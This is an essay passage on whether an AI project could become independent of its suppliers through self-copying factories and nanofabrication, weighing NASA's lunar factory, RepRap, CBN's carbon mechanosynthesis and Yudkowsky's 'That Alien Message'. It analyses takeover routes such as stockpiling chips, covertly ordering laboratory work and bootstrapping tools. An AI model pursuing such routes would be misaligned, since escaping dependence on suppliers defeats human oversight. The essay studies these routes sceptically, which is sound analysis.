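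The next table starts with one factory, and each factory can copy itself once a year if it has the parts. It assumes that factories never wear out and that nobody saves unused imports for later.

| Imported share | Most new factories per year | Factories after 10 years | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 43 | 93 |
| 1% | 50 | 264 | 764 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,012 | 6,012 |
| None | No limit | 1,024 | About 1 million |

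In every row, growth is exponential at first, because a few factories can't use all the imports that arrive. It becomes linear once there are enough factories to use them all. If the imported parts wear out, growth eventually stops, because every shipment goes to replacing them. With parts that last six years, which is typical of data-centre processors, 50 tonnes a year could keep no more than 30 factories running if 10% of each factory is imported, or 300 if 1% is.

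A project could keep growing exponentially by eliminating its last imports, so that *m* is zero, or by halving *m*, the imported share, every time the number of factories doubled. The second approach would work for a while, but each reduction would probably be harder than the last.

The more ordinary solution is for the factories to sell what they make and buy parts with the money, so that *J* grows along with their output. But once the project is buying most of what its suppliers make, it can grow no faster than they do, unless it needs fewer of their parts per factory. If chipmakers expand by 20% a year, a project that needs a fixed number of chips per factory will eventually grow by about 20% a year too, even if its robots could double every year. This example illustrates Hanson's argument for interdependence.

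### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA summer study included the most detailed early attempt to design a factory with no imported parts. Its designers planned to land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, where robots would pave a site, mine the soil and put up a roof of solar cells. Inside, one set of machines would separate the soil into useful elements, another would make parts and a third would assemble them. After a year of setup, the seed would produce 100 tons of its own components each year, using about 1.7 megawatts of power.

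The mass and copying time in this design are mostly starting assumptions. Freitas and Zachary explain that they chose a mass of 100 tons because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and because a former head of NASA had already used the figure in public. They chose a copying time of one year for similar reasons. They then checked whether a seed of that size was plausible, but called their numbers "only crude estimates". Their power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

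Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves had found that such factories could supply 90% to 96% of their own materials. NASA calls the remainder "vitamin parts" because they are essential but needed only in small amounts. Examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to Freitas and Merkle, the lunar factory team wanted the factory to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, though people on Earth might still supply some of the control.

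The team's calculations show why the last few per cent are so expensive. For each element, they worked out how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

soil per kilogram of product = element's share of the product ÷ (element's share of the soil × fraction recovered).

If an element makes up 1% of the product and 0.1% of the soil, and the factory recovers 93% of it, the factory needs about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The element that is scarcest relative to need determines the total, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil. A factory made from the 84 elements that American industry used would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Designing out most of the rare elements reduced this to 18 elements and 45 kilograms. But in every case examined, 2 to 14 kilograms was enough for 90% closure.

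NASA therefore concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, but that it might be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and ship the rest from Earth. That makes sense for a small factory, but Freitas and Zachary projected that after 18 years of uninterrupted growth, the lunar factory could produce more than 4 billion tons a year, about as much as all human industry at the time. Supplying 5% of that from Earth would mean launching 200 million tons of cargo every year.

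Chips are the least convincing part of the lunar factory design. Freitas and Merkle report that the chip plant would weigh seven tons and use about 20 kilowatts. A modern fab uses around 3,000 times as much power. Most of that gap could be because a modern fab makes many more chips, and a lunar factory could have run on simple chips. But an AI project would have to make the kind of chips its AI runs on, or find a way to run the AI on simpler ones.

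### Printers and modular robots

The self-copying machines that people have built are much less complete. RepRap is an open-source 3D printer that melts plastic filament and deposits it in layers. In May 2008, a RepRap at Bath University finished printing the plastic parts for a second one. People supplied everything else and assembled the second machine, which then printed a part of its own.

The RepRap printer can be described as about half or about a tenth self-made, depending on the measure. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the printer made 48% of its own parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, but only 13% including them. The first model weighed 14 kilograms and contained 1.2 litres of printed plastic, so it made roughly a tenth of itself by weight.

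Sells (2009) estimated in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* that design changes could soon raise the figure from 48% to 67%. Three new print heads, for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic, might eventually raise it to 94%. He did not expect the printer to make its own motors, cable, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. The RepRap project likewise says on its website that future versions will make their own circuitry, but not the chips.

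RepRap nevertheless spread quickly. There were four printers at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that two and a half years later there were about 4,500 machines based on the design. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Some of these machines could not print their own parts, and nobody knew how many had been made by other RepRaps. Growth could be exponential even though about 90% of each printer's weight came from outside, because shops could easily supply enough motors and electronics for a few thousand hobbyists.

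A RepRap could print the plastic parts for another one in only about three days. The number of printers was limited instead by the need for someone to want a second one, buy the other parts and assemble it. Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that by then hardly any owners were printing printers for other people, and that a mass-produced machine cost much less than a home-made one. Specialised factories had outcompeted a machine that made more of itself, as Hanson would have predicted.

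RepRap's inventor, Adrian Bowyer, never wanted it to be independent. He and his co-authors pointed out that almost every living species relies on others, and that only a few microbes can live on minerals alone. They compared RepRap to a flower that gives bees nectar in return for help reproducing, since people who assembled the printers got useful objects in return. This is a good reason to expect that most self-copying machines will depend on trade, because trade is usually the easier way to multiply, but it is weaker evidence about what a project would do if it expected its suppliers to cut it off.

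Research on modular robots addresses a different part of the problem, assembly. Jones and colleagues describe a robot from 2003 that could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds, given ready-made subsystems and three assembly stations. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets for attaching to other modules. A five-module robot moved around and picked up five loose modules, which folded into a second robot and broke away. A three-module robot did the same with three.

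A person steered the parent robots throughout and judged by eye whether the modules had connected. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each design and have not yet tested whether the new robots can make copies of their own. The robots make none of their own parts, so their imported share is 100%. The experiments show that simple machines can assemble complicated ones from finished modules, which is closer to inserting the fuse than to running the lunar factory.

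### The last expensive chip

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky also thought rivals could stay close behind a leader because machines could be partly self-copying. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or even 99% of itself and still need one last expensive computer chip. He inferred that if 25 countries were racing and shared some of their results, none would acquire self-copying machines overnight. By the time the first country had machines that could copy themselves from prepared feedstock, others would already be building some of the machines on assembly lines. By the time the first country's machines could copy themselves from raw materials in their surroundings, many other countries would have reached the feedstock stage.

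This is a plausible account of the engineering, but growth may not be as gradual. Going from 99.9% to 100% may be a small technical step, but it removes the limit on growth. In the table above, the factories that import 0.1% keep pace with the fully self-copying ones for nine years, but by year 20 they are behind by a factor of about 170. Rivals who are nearly as advanced therefore stay close for the first several doublings, and have about that long to reach full self-manufacture themselves. That means years if the machines double every year, but only hours for Drexler's nanofactories.

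Rivals whose machines can't make every part may be able to buy more of the missing parts as they grow. An owner of fully self-copying machines therefore gains most when the suppliers of those parts can't expand quickly, which is roughly true of the companies that make advanced chips today.

A project could reduce its need for chips without learning to make them. NASA's designers considered controlling their factory from Earth, and a central data centre could similarly direct large numbers of simple machines. The machines would still need motors, sensors and some electronics, but their chips could be older kinds that are easier to make, and the number of advanced chips would not have to double every time the number of machines did. This would weaken the interdependence argument, though the data centre would still need replacement processors.

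It could also buy chips in advance. If each new machine needs its own, a stockpile lasts for

number of doublings = log₂(1 + machines the stockpile can equip ÷ machines at the start).

Suppose a project has a million suitable chips, uses one per robot and starts with 16,000 robots, about the number of humanoids manufacturers made in 2025. The stockpile would last for six doublings. A second million chips would add only one more doubling, because each doubling uses twice as many chips as the last.

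If the robots doubled every year, an initial stockpile of a million chips would last six years, by which time the project would have about a million robots and the earliest chips in heavy use would be wearing out. A new chip plant takes five years, so the stockpile could just about last until one was ready, provided the project started on the plant immediately and could also make or buy the lithography machines and pure materials to run it. If the machines doubled every hour, the same stockpile would run out in six hours. Nobody could build an ordinary chip plant that quickly, so the machines would have to make their own computers from the start.

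## Whether general nanofabrication is feasible

A machine that made its own computers within hours would have to rely on nanofabrication. The idea that this is possible combines three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that a machine can place single atoms in chosen positions and bond them there. The second is that it can do this quickly and accurately enough to make useful products. The third is that such a machine could make nearly everything, including copies of itself. Laboratories have established the first claim for a few materials, but the case for the other two still rests mostly on calculations and on the example of living cells.

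### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known dispute about feasibility began in September 2001, when the chemist Richard Smalley published "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots" in *Scientific American*. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. He argued that Drexler's assembler could not work, for two reasons.

Smalley called one of his two objections the "fat fingers" problem. When an atom forms a bond, its neighbours shift too, and he estimated that five to fifteen atoms take part in an ordinary reaction. He thought a machine would have to hold all of them to control the result. Its fingers would be made of atoms too, so enough of them would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. His other objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

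Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler needs no fingers of this kind. The new piece arrives already bonded to a tool, and the atoms around the target stay put because they are part of the workpiece. The machine only has to bring the piece to the workpiece at the right place and angle. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without gripping every atom. Stickiness then becomes a problem of designing a tool that holds the piece less firmly than the workpiece will.

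The argument continued in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. He doubted that simply pushing two molecules together without enzymes would produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his proposed factory would not use enzymes or solvent, because machinery would position the reactive molecules. Smalley thought this was not realistic chemistry.

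Ribosomes show that Smalley's objection was too strong as a claim about all molecular machines. But Drexler had no working tool, and his reply was too general to predict which reactions would succeed, how often they would fail or how many materials they could make.

*A Matter of Size* (2006), the U.S. National Research Council's review of the federal nanotechnology programme, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions a factory like Drexler's might use, or its error rate, speed and energy efficiency. It did not call such a factory impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experiments. This verdict was fair in 2006, and laboratories have since measured some of these quantities for a few reactions.

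### What living cells prove

Cells are the best evidence that molecular machines can multiply. In a rich broth, the bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes. Each of its ribosomes can add about 20 amino acids a second to a growing protein, with roughly one wrong amino acid in every few thousand. The cell copies its DNA far more accurately, making about one mistake or fewer per billion letters, because enzymes check the new strand and replace letters that don't match.

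Cells show that physics allows fast and accurate self-copying at the molecular scale. But a cell does it with soft proteins in water, where random jostling brings most of the parts together. It never has to hold a rigid arm over a fixed spot and add an atom there, and cells don't make metal machinery or computer chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that engineers can go beyond evolution, but machines such as jet engines don't reproduce themselves. Cells do, but they make only a narrow range of products. Human industry makes a huge range but needs much of the world economy to reproduce its factories. A general nanofactory would have to combine the cell's compactness with industry's range, and nothing that exists has both.

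Researchers have also built simple machines from the cell's own materials. *A cargo-sorting DNA robot* (Thubagere et al., 2017) describes a robot made from a single strand of DNA that moved randomly across a flat DNA surface, picked up two kinds of molecules and sorted them into separate piles. One robot took about a day to sort six molecules. In 2016, chemists at the University of Manchester reported an arm made from a small organic molecule, which moved a cargo about two nanometres when they changed the acidity of the solution. The transfer succeeded for 79% to 85% of the cargoes. Enormous numbers of these machines can work at once in a test tube, which is a great advantage, but they move finished molecules and don't build anything from them. They are still a long way from the protein machines that Drexler hoped would build tougher machines.

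### Moving atoms with a probe

The other approach starts with large machines. A scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM, holds a sharp tip about a nanometre above a surface and measures a tiny current across the gap. The current changes so steeply with distance that the tip can map individual atoms, and it can also move them. In 1989 Donald Eigler of IBM spent 22 hours spelling the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms.

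Most later work has also involved sliding atoms or molecules across a surface, because lifting them and putting them down is much harder. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of experiments by Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham and explains why. The main difficulty is the microscope's tip. Operators seldom know exactly which atoms are at its end, and they often repair a bad tip by pushing it into the surface until its shape changes. Depositing an atom also involves close contact, so it can spoil the tip.

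The Nottingham group put down five single copper atoms in a row, but describes such runs as exceptional. More often, the tip places one atom and then drops a clump of two, three or more. Other groups have transferred single atoms consistently over hundreds of attempts. Placing atoms from above can also make structures that sliding them across the surface can't. The Nottingham group built a compact triangle of three copper atoms this way, whereas sliding a third atom up to a pair always produced a straight line.

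On silicon, researchers used a microscope tip to flip a tilted pair of surface atoms from one position to the other. In hundreds of attempts on the surface's normal pattern, they never flipped one pair without also flipping a neighbour. This is a milder version of the problem that worried Smalley. Neighbouring atoms affect the result, but they can affect it in the same way every time, so an engineer can allow for them.

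Automation is also improving. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes publicly funded work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where a program learned by trial and error to choose the voltage, current and speed for moving carbon monoxide molecules over copper. It arranged 37 of them into a lattice, though a person had to restore the tip when it changed. In an earlier test, the program counted a molecule as placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of its target, about the distance between neighbouring copper atoms. The molecules rest on the metal and can slide across it, so the program did not have to form strong bonds between them.

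### Carbon on silicon

The experiments closest to Drexler's mechanosynthesis come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. Wang, in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, says CBN grew out of a secretive start-up called Nanofactory, and that CBN's parent, the Canadian Bank Note Company, was initially interested in unforgeable documents. He says the Canadian government contributed $40 million. Wang was an early investor, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm for the results somewhat.

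CBN's method deals with the unknown tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, made a silicon probe with a flat, clean end, which they can heat and reuse at least a dozen times. They scattered tall, rigid molecules on another piece of silicon below the probe. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip pointing upwards, so it produces an image of the flat probe and can also react with it, making the probe the workpiece. They first used the molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the probe, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

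Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. Each tool molecule is a small cage of carbon with one germanium atom, and the germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. The steps are:

1. Coat the probe with hydrogen, then use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms where the carbon should go.
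2. Raise the voltage on a tool molecule until its iodine cap comes off, leaving a reactive end.
3. Line the tool up with the gap and turn the voltage off.
4. Bring the surfaces together and pull them apart, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper each time and taking an image after each attempt.
5. When the image changes, inspect the site with a fresh molecule.

According to simulations by Cowie and colleagues, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon as the surfaces approach. As the surfaces separate, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, and the pair falls sideways to bridge the gap. The team repeated the procedure to draw an X from nine pairs (18 carbon atoms). They also added pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before.

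A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), reports results on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The table combines the counts from CBN's three papers. Four kelvin is about −269°C, and 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, is about −196°C.

| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28 |
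| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

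These results answer Smalley's objections for a few reactions. The tool approaches in a straight line, nothing grips the surrounding atoms, and the carbon usually detaches. But the same tool succeeded 93% of the time on a prepared site and only 54% on bare silicon, where it often tore out a silicon atom instead, so Smalley was right that the surroundings matter a great deal. The redesigned tool, which has shorter legs and carbon in place of germanium, removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind. However, a run of 100 successes is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

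Theory alone could not have supplied these numbers. The two bonds that compete when the tool pulls back, carbon to germanium and carbon to silicon, differ by only about 1% in calculated strength, so the National Research Council had good reason to want experiments.

The evidence also has weaknesses. All three papers come from CBN, which hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues don't publish their underlying data because the company treats it as intellectual property. Researchers infer what they have built from images, which can mislead. Alonso Perez and colleagues note that microscopes once seemed to show the weak hydrogen bonds between molecules as bright lines, until other experiments found similar lines where no bond existed. CBN doesn't rely on single images, though. Cowie and colleagues compare them with simulated images and with the change in the tool after each reaction,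 and they rule out several alternative structures. Independent replication would still make the case much stronger.

### Why diamond is harder

Freitas and Merkle originally wanted to build with diamond, whose stiffness would keep tiny machine parts in position. Their collaboration had hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, published in 2023 by a computational physicist writing as titotal, examined their progress. As far as titotal could tell, all the collaboration's listed publications were theoretical or computational.

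One of those papers simulated a tool much like CBN's, meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Lowering the tool released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so the pair would bond readily to the surface. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind then took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply, but pulling the pair off with the tool took about 1 electronvolt less. In the simulations, a tool with germanium at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon failed every time. Two of the tools would also stick together if they touched. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe.

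Moriarty's group was the only experimental team in the collaboration. He told titotal that it gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so difficult to image that researchers could hardly check whether a reaction had worked. The group then moved to silicon, where it made the atomic switch.

Titotal concluded that nanofactories were more than 60 years away at the existing pace of research, if they were possible at all, and that diamond was probably the wrong material. The time estimate now looks less secure. When titotal wrote that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", CBN was working in secret, and one reader replied that at least two private companies were pursuing it. Titotal had described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard, and CBN has since placed hundreds. But CBN placed them on silicon, which titotal had suggested would have been a better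 choice than diamond. Nobody in the collaboration or at CBN has reported building on diamond this way, so the practical objection to diamond still stands.

Other readers replied that diamond was only an example, and that a hostile AI could use engineered bacteria or something nobody had thought of. But bacteria don't make chips or power stations, so this reply gives little support to the idea that a general factory is feasible. Another reader added that people should become at least a little less confident in a claim when its main example turns out to be unworkable.

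### From one tool to a microgram

Even a microgram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. As diamond, it would form a cube about as wide as a human hair. The time for a single tool to place them all is

time = number of atoms ÷ atoms placed per second.

CBN's papers report successes and failures rather than placements per hour, so the table starts from Eigler's 1989 rate. He was only sliding xenon atoms, so his rate is a rough guide to the speed of work with strong bonds. The last row uses the speed Drexler calculated for the molecular arm he designed.

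| Rate per tool | Time for one tool to place a microgram | Tools needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 35 atoms in 22 hours | 3.6 trillion years | 1.3 million billion |
| 1 atom per second | 1.6 billion years | 580 billion |
| 1,000 atoms per second | 1.6 million years | 580 million |
| 1 million atoms per second | 1,600 years | 580,000 |

Smalley and Phoenix both saw that a single machine would be far too slow, and that machines able to copy themselves would solve this. Before machines can copy themselves, however, somebody has to make a large number of tools by other means.

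Chemistry can supply the tools, since an ordinary reaction makes trillions of identical molecules at once, but using them all together is harder. In CBN's method, the operator lines up one molecule, watches it and approaches in steps of 50 picometres. If two surfaces a centimetre wide carried billions of tools, and one movement had to bring every tool to the same depth within 50 picometres, the surfaces would have to be flat and parallel to within five parts in a billion. Cowie and colleagues' simulations suggest that the method also works when a tool goes deeper, which would relax this requirement. Alternatively, each tool, or each small group of tools, could have its own motor and sensor.

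CBN also uses each tool molecule only once. The molecule weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so a microgram of product would use up 20 micrograms of tools. If each tool needed its own patch of silicon 100 nanometres square, roughly the largest area one image covers, the 20 micrograms of tools would occupy 250 square metres. A factory would need reloadable tools. One earlier technique restores its tip with every move by swapping a tin atom in the surface for a silicon atom on the tip, but Alonso Perez and colleagues say it depends on a lucky combination of materials.

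Errors build up too. If each operation fails with probability *p*, and failures are independent, then

chance that *n* operations all succeed = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If every placement had the 93% success rate of a first carbon pair, nine placements would all succeed on the first try about 54% of the time, and a hundred would do so about once in a thousand attempts. A part that took a million operations would need an error rate near one in 100 million per operation to come out perfect 99% of the time. CBN's overall failure rate on prepared silicon was about 7% (24 in 351). Drexler assumed that a mature factory would fail once in 10¹⁵ operations.

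A machine that can find and fix its mistakes, as cells do when they copy DNA, could tolerate a much higher failure rate at each step. Other laboratories have already put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon, a repair the Nottingham group had tried without success. Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one of their reactions had left behind. But these repairs require taking an image and working out what went wrong, which would be slow if a machine had to do it after each of a million steps. A faster machine would need tools that fail much less often or that reveal a failure without an image.

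### Energy and heat

The energy needed to place atoms seems manageable. In the diamond simulation, pulling a tool away takes about 5 electronvolts for every pair of carbon atoms. At that rate, a kilogram of carbon would take about 20 megajoules (5.6 kilowatt-hours), a fifth of Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. A real factory would use more than 20 megajoules, because it also has to prepare its tools and run its motors and computers.

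Almost all of this energy would end up as heat that the factory has to get rid of. At Freitas's rate, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would draw 28 kilowatts. About a third of a litre of cooling water per second, warming by 20°C, could carry that heat away. Removing this much heat is practical for a machine with plumbing, but much less so for a free-living one that has to release it into air.

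The cold in CBN's experiments would be a bigger problem. A refrigerator needs at least this much work to move heat from a cold machine to a warm room:

minimum work = heat × (room temperature − machine temperature) ÷ machine temperature,

with temperatures in kelvin. With the room at 300 K, removing 20 megajoules from a machine at 4 K takes at least 1,480 megajoules. At 77 K it takes 58. Real refrigerators need considerably more. The successful silicon removals at 77 K are therefore an important step towards manufacturing, but CBN has yet to report placing carbon at that temperature, let alone at room temperature, where atoms and tools shake much more.

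Raw materials also limit growth. A shortage of iron often holds back algae and bacteria, even though iron is one of the most common elements and they need very little of it. Machines made largely from a scarcer metal would run short of it sooner. Carbon is easier to find, but CBN's tools would use about three kilograms of germanium and five of iodine for every kilogram of carbon they placed, unless the factory recovered and reused those elements.

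### From carbon to nearly everything

One critic on LessWrong argues that microscopic self-copying machines could not do better than living cells, because every possible internal environment causes problems. If the inside is dry, the parts stick together, since forces between surfaces matter more at small sizes. A vacuum has the same problem, and gas would leak in whenever the machine took in raw material. If the inside is wet, metal parts corrode, and the highly reactive molecules needed to build diamond would react with everything around them.

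The critic also argues that the machine would need enzymes to handle its fuel and feedstock. Enzymes work by changing shape, so they must be flexible, and at room temperature a flexible tool shakes too much to place atoms accurately. Once a machine has all the enzymes it needs, it is more or less a cell, and its mechanical arms do little except build more arms. A diamond shell would add another problem, because at low temperatures the machine could not take the shell apart to grow.

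CBN's experiments weaken one part of this argument. Its tools are stiff cages, not enzymes, and the microscope's movement supplies the force that breaks the bonds. The microscope also detects when a reaction has happened, which the critic thought only a flexible tool could do. But CBN needs extreme cold, a very good vacuum and a laboratory full of equipment, so the results are little help in fitting the whole process inside something the size of a bacterium.

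The argument is also much weaker against a desktop factory than against a free-living replicator. A factory could maintain a vacuum with ordinary pumps, get power by wire and use larger machines to purify its chemicals. One reader replied to the critic that many of the objections depend on energy arriving in molecules, as it does in cells, when electricity or moving parts could carry it into a vacuum chamber. Another reader suggested using cells to gather materials and multiply, and dry machinery to make products that cells can't. That seems more plausible than a robot bacterium made of diamond, but the dry machinery would have to copy itself or get its parts from elsewhere.

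Making nearly everything would require a much wider range of chemistry than anyone has demonstrated. CBN's tools can remove hydrogen and silicon and add carbon two atoms at a time. The largest pattern it has published contains 18 carbon atoms and lies flat on the surface. A factory that could copy itself would need conductors, insulators, bearings, motors, sensors and computers, and a way to release finished parts and join them. Drexler's designs avoid part of this problem by making most components from a few stiff materials. A short list of reliable reactions might then be enough, though nobody knows how short it could be.

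A less general machine could still be valuable. Cowie and colleagues hope to use theirs for molecular electronics and silicon-based quantum computers, where the position of a single atom can matter and customers might pay a great deal for a tiny amount of product. Such a machine could improve the most difficult components in a computer, but its owner would still buy silicon, vacuum pumps and refrigeration from other companies.

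## Whether intelligence alone can reach the first nanofactory

A project that wanted a nanofactory would have to invent it while still buying silicon, vacuum pumps, chips and electricity from other companies. This is the bootstrapping problem, and it looks like a circle:

- To do without suppliers, an AI needs nanofabrication.
- To invent nanofabrication, it needs great intelligence. Hanson thought that even running a nanofactory would take far more advanced AI than anyone had when he wrote.
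- To be that intelligent, it needs chips and power, which come from the suppliers.

The circle is less of an obstacle than it looks, because the project doesn't need to be independent at the start.

### Ways out of the circle

An AI can become intelligent on chips bought in the ordinary way, then use that intelligence to design something better. Processors last about five to seven years, so if suppliers cut the project off too early, it would have roughly that long after its last delivery to develop a machine that could make computers. How far AI can improve on a fixed stock of chips is a separate question.

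The project could also start with cruder tools and use each one to build the next. Machinists made the first good lathe with cruder tools, and Drexler hoped to get from protein machines to tougher ones in the same way. How long this takes depends on whether the later steps go faster. If the first step took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole process would take less than four years, however many steps it had. If every step took two years, ten steps would take twenty. Every step also has to work. With a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, the chance of completing them all is only about 35%, although an AI might find a way around a failed step or try a different sequence of tools.

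A third option is to pay commercial laboratories, which already make and test molecules for clients who never visit them. The project wouldn't need its own laboratory, but it would have to wait for results, and the laboratory could refuse an order or report it.

None of this is impossible, so the circular dependency doesn't prove that a nanofactory can't be built. But the early work would proceed at the pace of ordinary laboratory work unless the AI could do most of it by thinking.

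### How much a mind can learn from a little evidence

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story that argues for the power of thinking, set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, and people realise the pattern is a kind of picture. The picture contains about 4 million bits and takes seven weeks to arrive. The next one comes ten years later. Scientists use the time between pictures to work out what sort of space the objects in them occupy and how those objects move. By the fifth picture, after about 2.6 megabytes of data in total, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

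The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and humanity seems to be living in a simulation on their computers. People eventually get into the senders' network and learn the chemistry of the senders' world. They place orders with laboratories and pay an unsuspecting helper to do the manual work. The first tiny machines build a second kind, which build a third. The story includes all three ways out of the circle, since the humans think on someone else's hardware, hire laboratories and use each set of tools to build the next.

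In the story, the takeover lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. At the 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky and Soares now suggest for machines on existing hardware, three days would allow about 82 years of thought. That is still a long time to plan, but far less than the humans in the story have. The story also mentions no failed attempts at building the machines.

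Yudkowsky's argument starts from a result in information theory that one bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by likelihood. Twenty bits could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones, and a short video contains millions of bits. Human scientists learn far less from their data than this limit allows. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

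titotal, the physicist who criticised the diamond research, wrote a reply disputing this passage. Newton's theory explains a falling apple with a much simpler equation, and the two theories differ by only about one part in a billion for an apple near the ground, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky could answer that he claimed only that the AI would consider general relativity. But someone designing a nanofactory needs to know which hypothesis is true, and thinking of the right one is only part of the work.

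Yudkowsky also accepts that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A LessWrong commenter used a similar point against him, arguing that a series of steps leading to a nanofactory may exist, but the information needed to find it may not be anywhere in the data people have collected. The commenter expected an AI to need many microscopes and vacuum chambers to test many small parts, improve its simulations with the results and then try something bigger.

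The missing information could be of two kinds. Physicists already know the laws that govern how atoms bond, so a powerful enough computer could in principle calculate how a new tool would behave. Other facts are specific to the equipment, such as the impurities in a particular batch of silicon or the vibration of a particular pump. An AI cannot work these out by reasoning alone, though it might design a machine that tolerates them.

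Even if the AI has to do experiments, a better mind could learn more from each one. If a test has a probability *p* of success, the average information from learning whether it succeeded is

information in bits = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A test with a 1% chance of success gives about 0.08 bits of information on average. One with a 50% chance gives one bit, about 12 times as much. Researchers who understand their subject well enough to choose tests with roughly even odds can therefore learn much faster than those who choose tests that are unlikely to succeed. This advantage is smaller than being able to deduce physics from a falling apple, but it would apply to almost every experiment in a long programme.

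### What simulation can and cannot replace

An AI that could simulate its tools accurately might avoid most of the experiments. The difficulty is that electrons affect one another, so an exact calculation has to consider every way they could be arranged together. Chemists describe the places an electron can occupy as orbitals, each of which holds up to two electrons with opposite spins. With *n* electrons in *n* orbitals, and half of them spinning each way, the number of arrangements is

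(number of ways to choose *n*/2 orbitals from *n*)².

| Electrons and orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 |
| 20 | 34 billion |
| 40 | 2 × 10²² |
| 72 | 2 × 10⁴¹ |

The last row covers the outer electrons of 18 carbon atoms, the same number as in the X that CBN drew on silicon. It leaves out the silicon and the tool.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of their separate arrangements. Doubling the number of atoms takes about eight times as much computing with the standard form of this method, and about 128 times as much with the usual form of coupled cluster, a more accurate method. Chemists can run density functional theory on hundreds of atoms, but it often gets the energy needed to start a reaction wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more.

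That sounds small, but reaction speeds are very sensitive to energy. For a reaction driven by heat,

rate ∝ e^(−*E* ÷ *θ*),

where *E* is the energy needed to start the reaction and *θ* is the typical thermal energy of an atom, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. An error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted rate by a factor of nearly 50. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the factor is more than 3 million, although such reactions are also much rarer in the cold. The two bonds that compete when CBN's carbon tool pulls away differ by only about 1% in calculated strength, or a few hundredths of an electronvolt, so the choice between them is too close for this method to settle reliably. Simulations of the germanium tool for diamond have already given conflicting answers.

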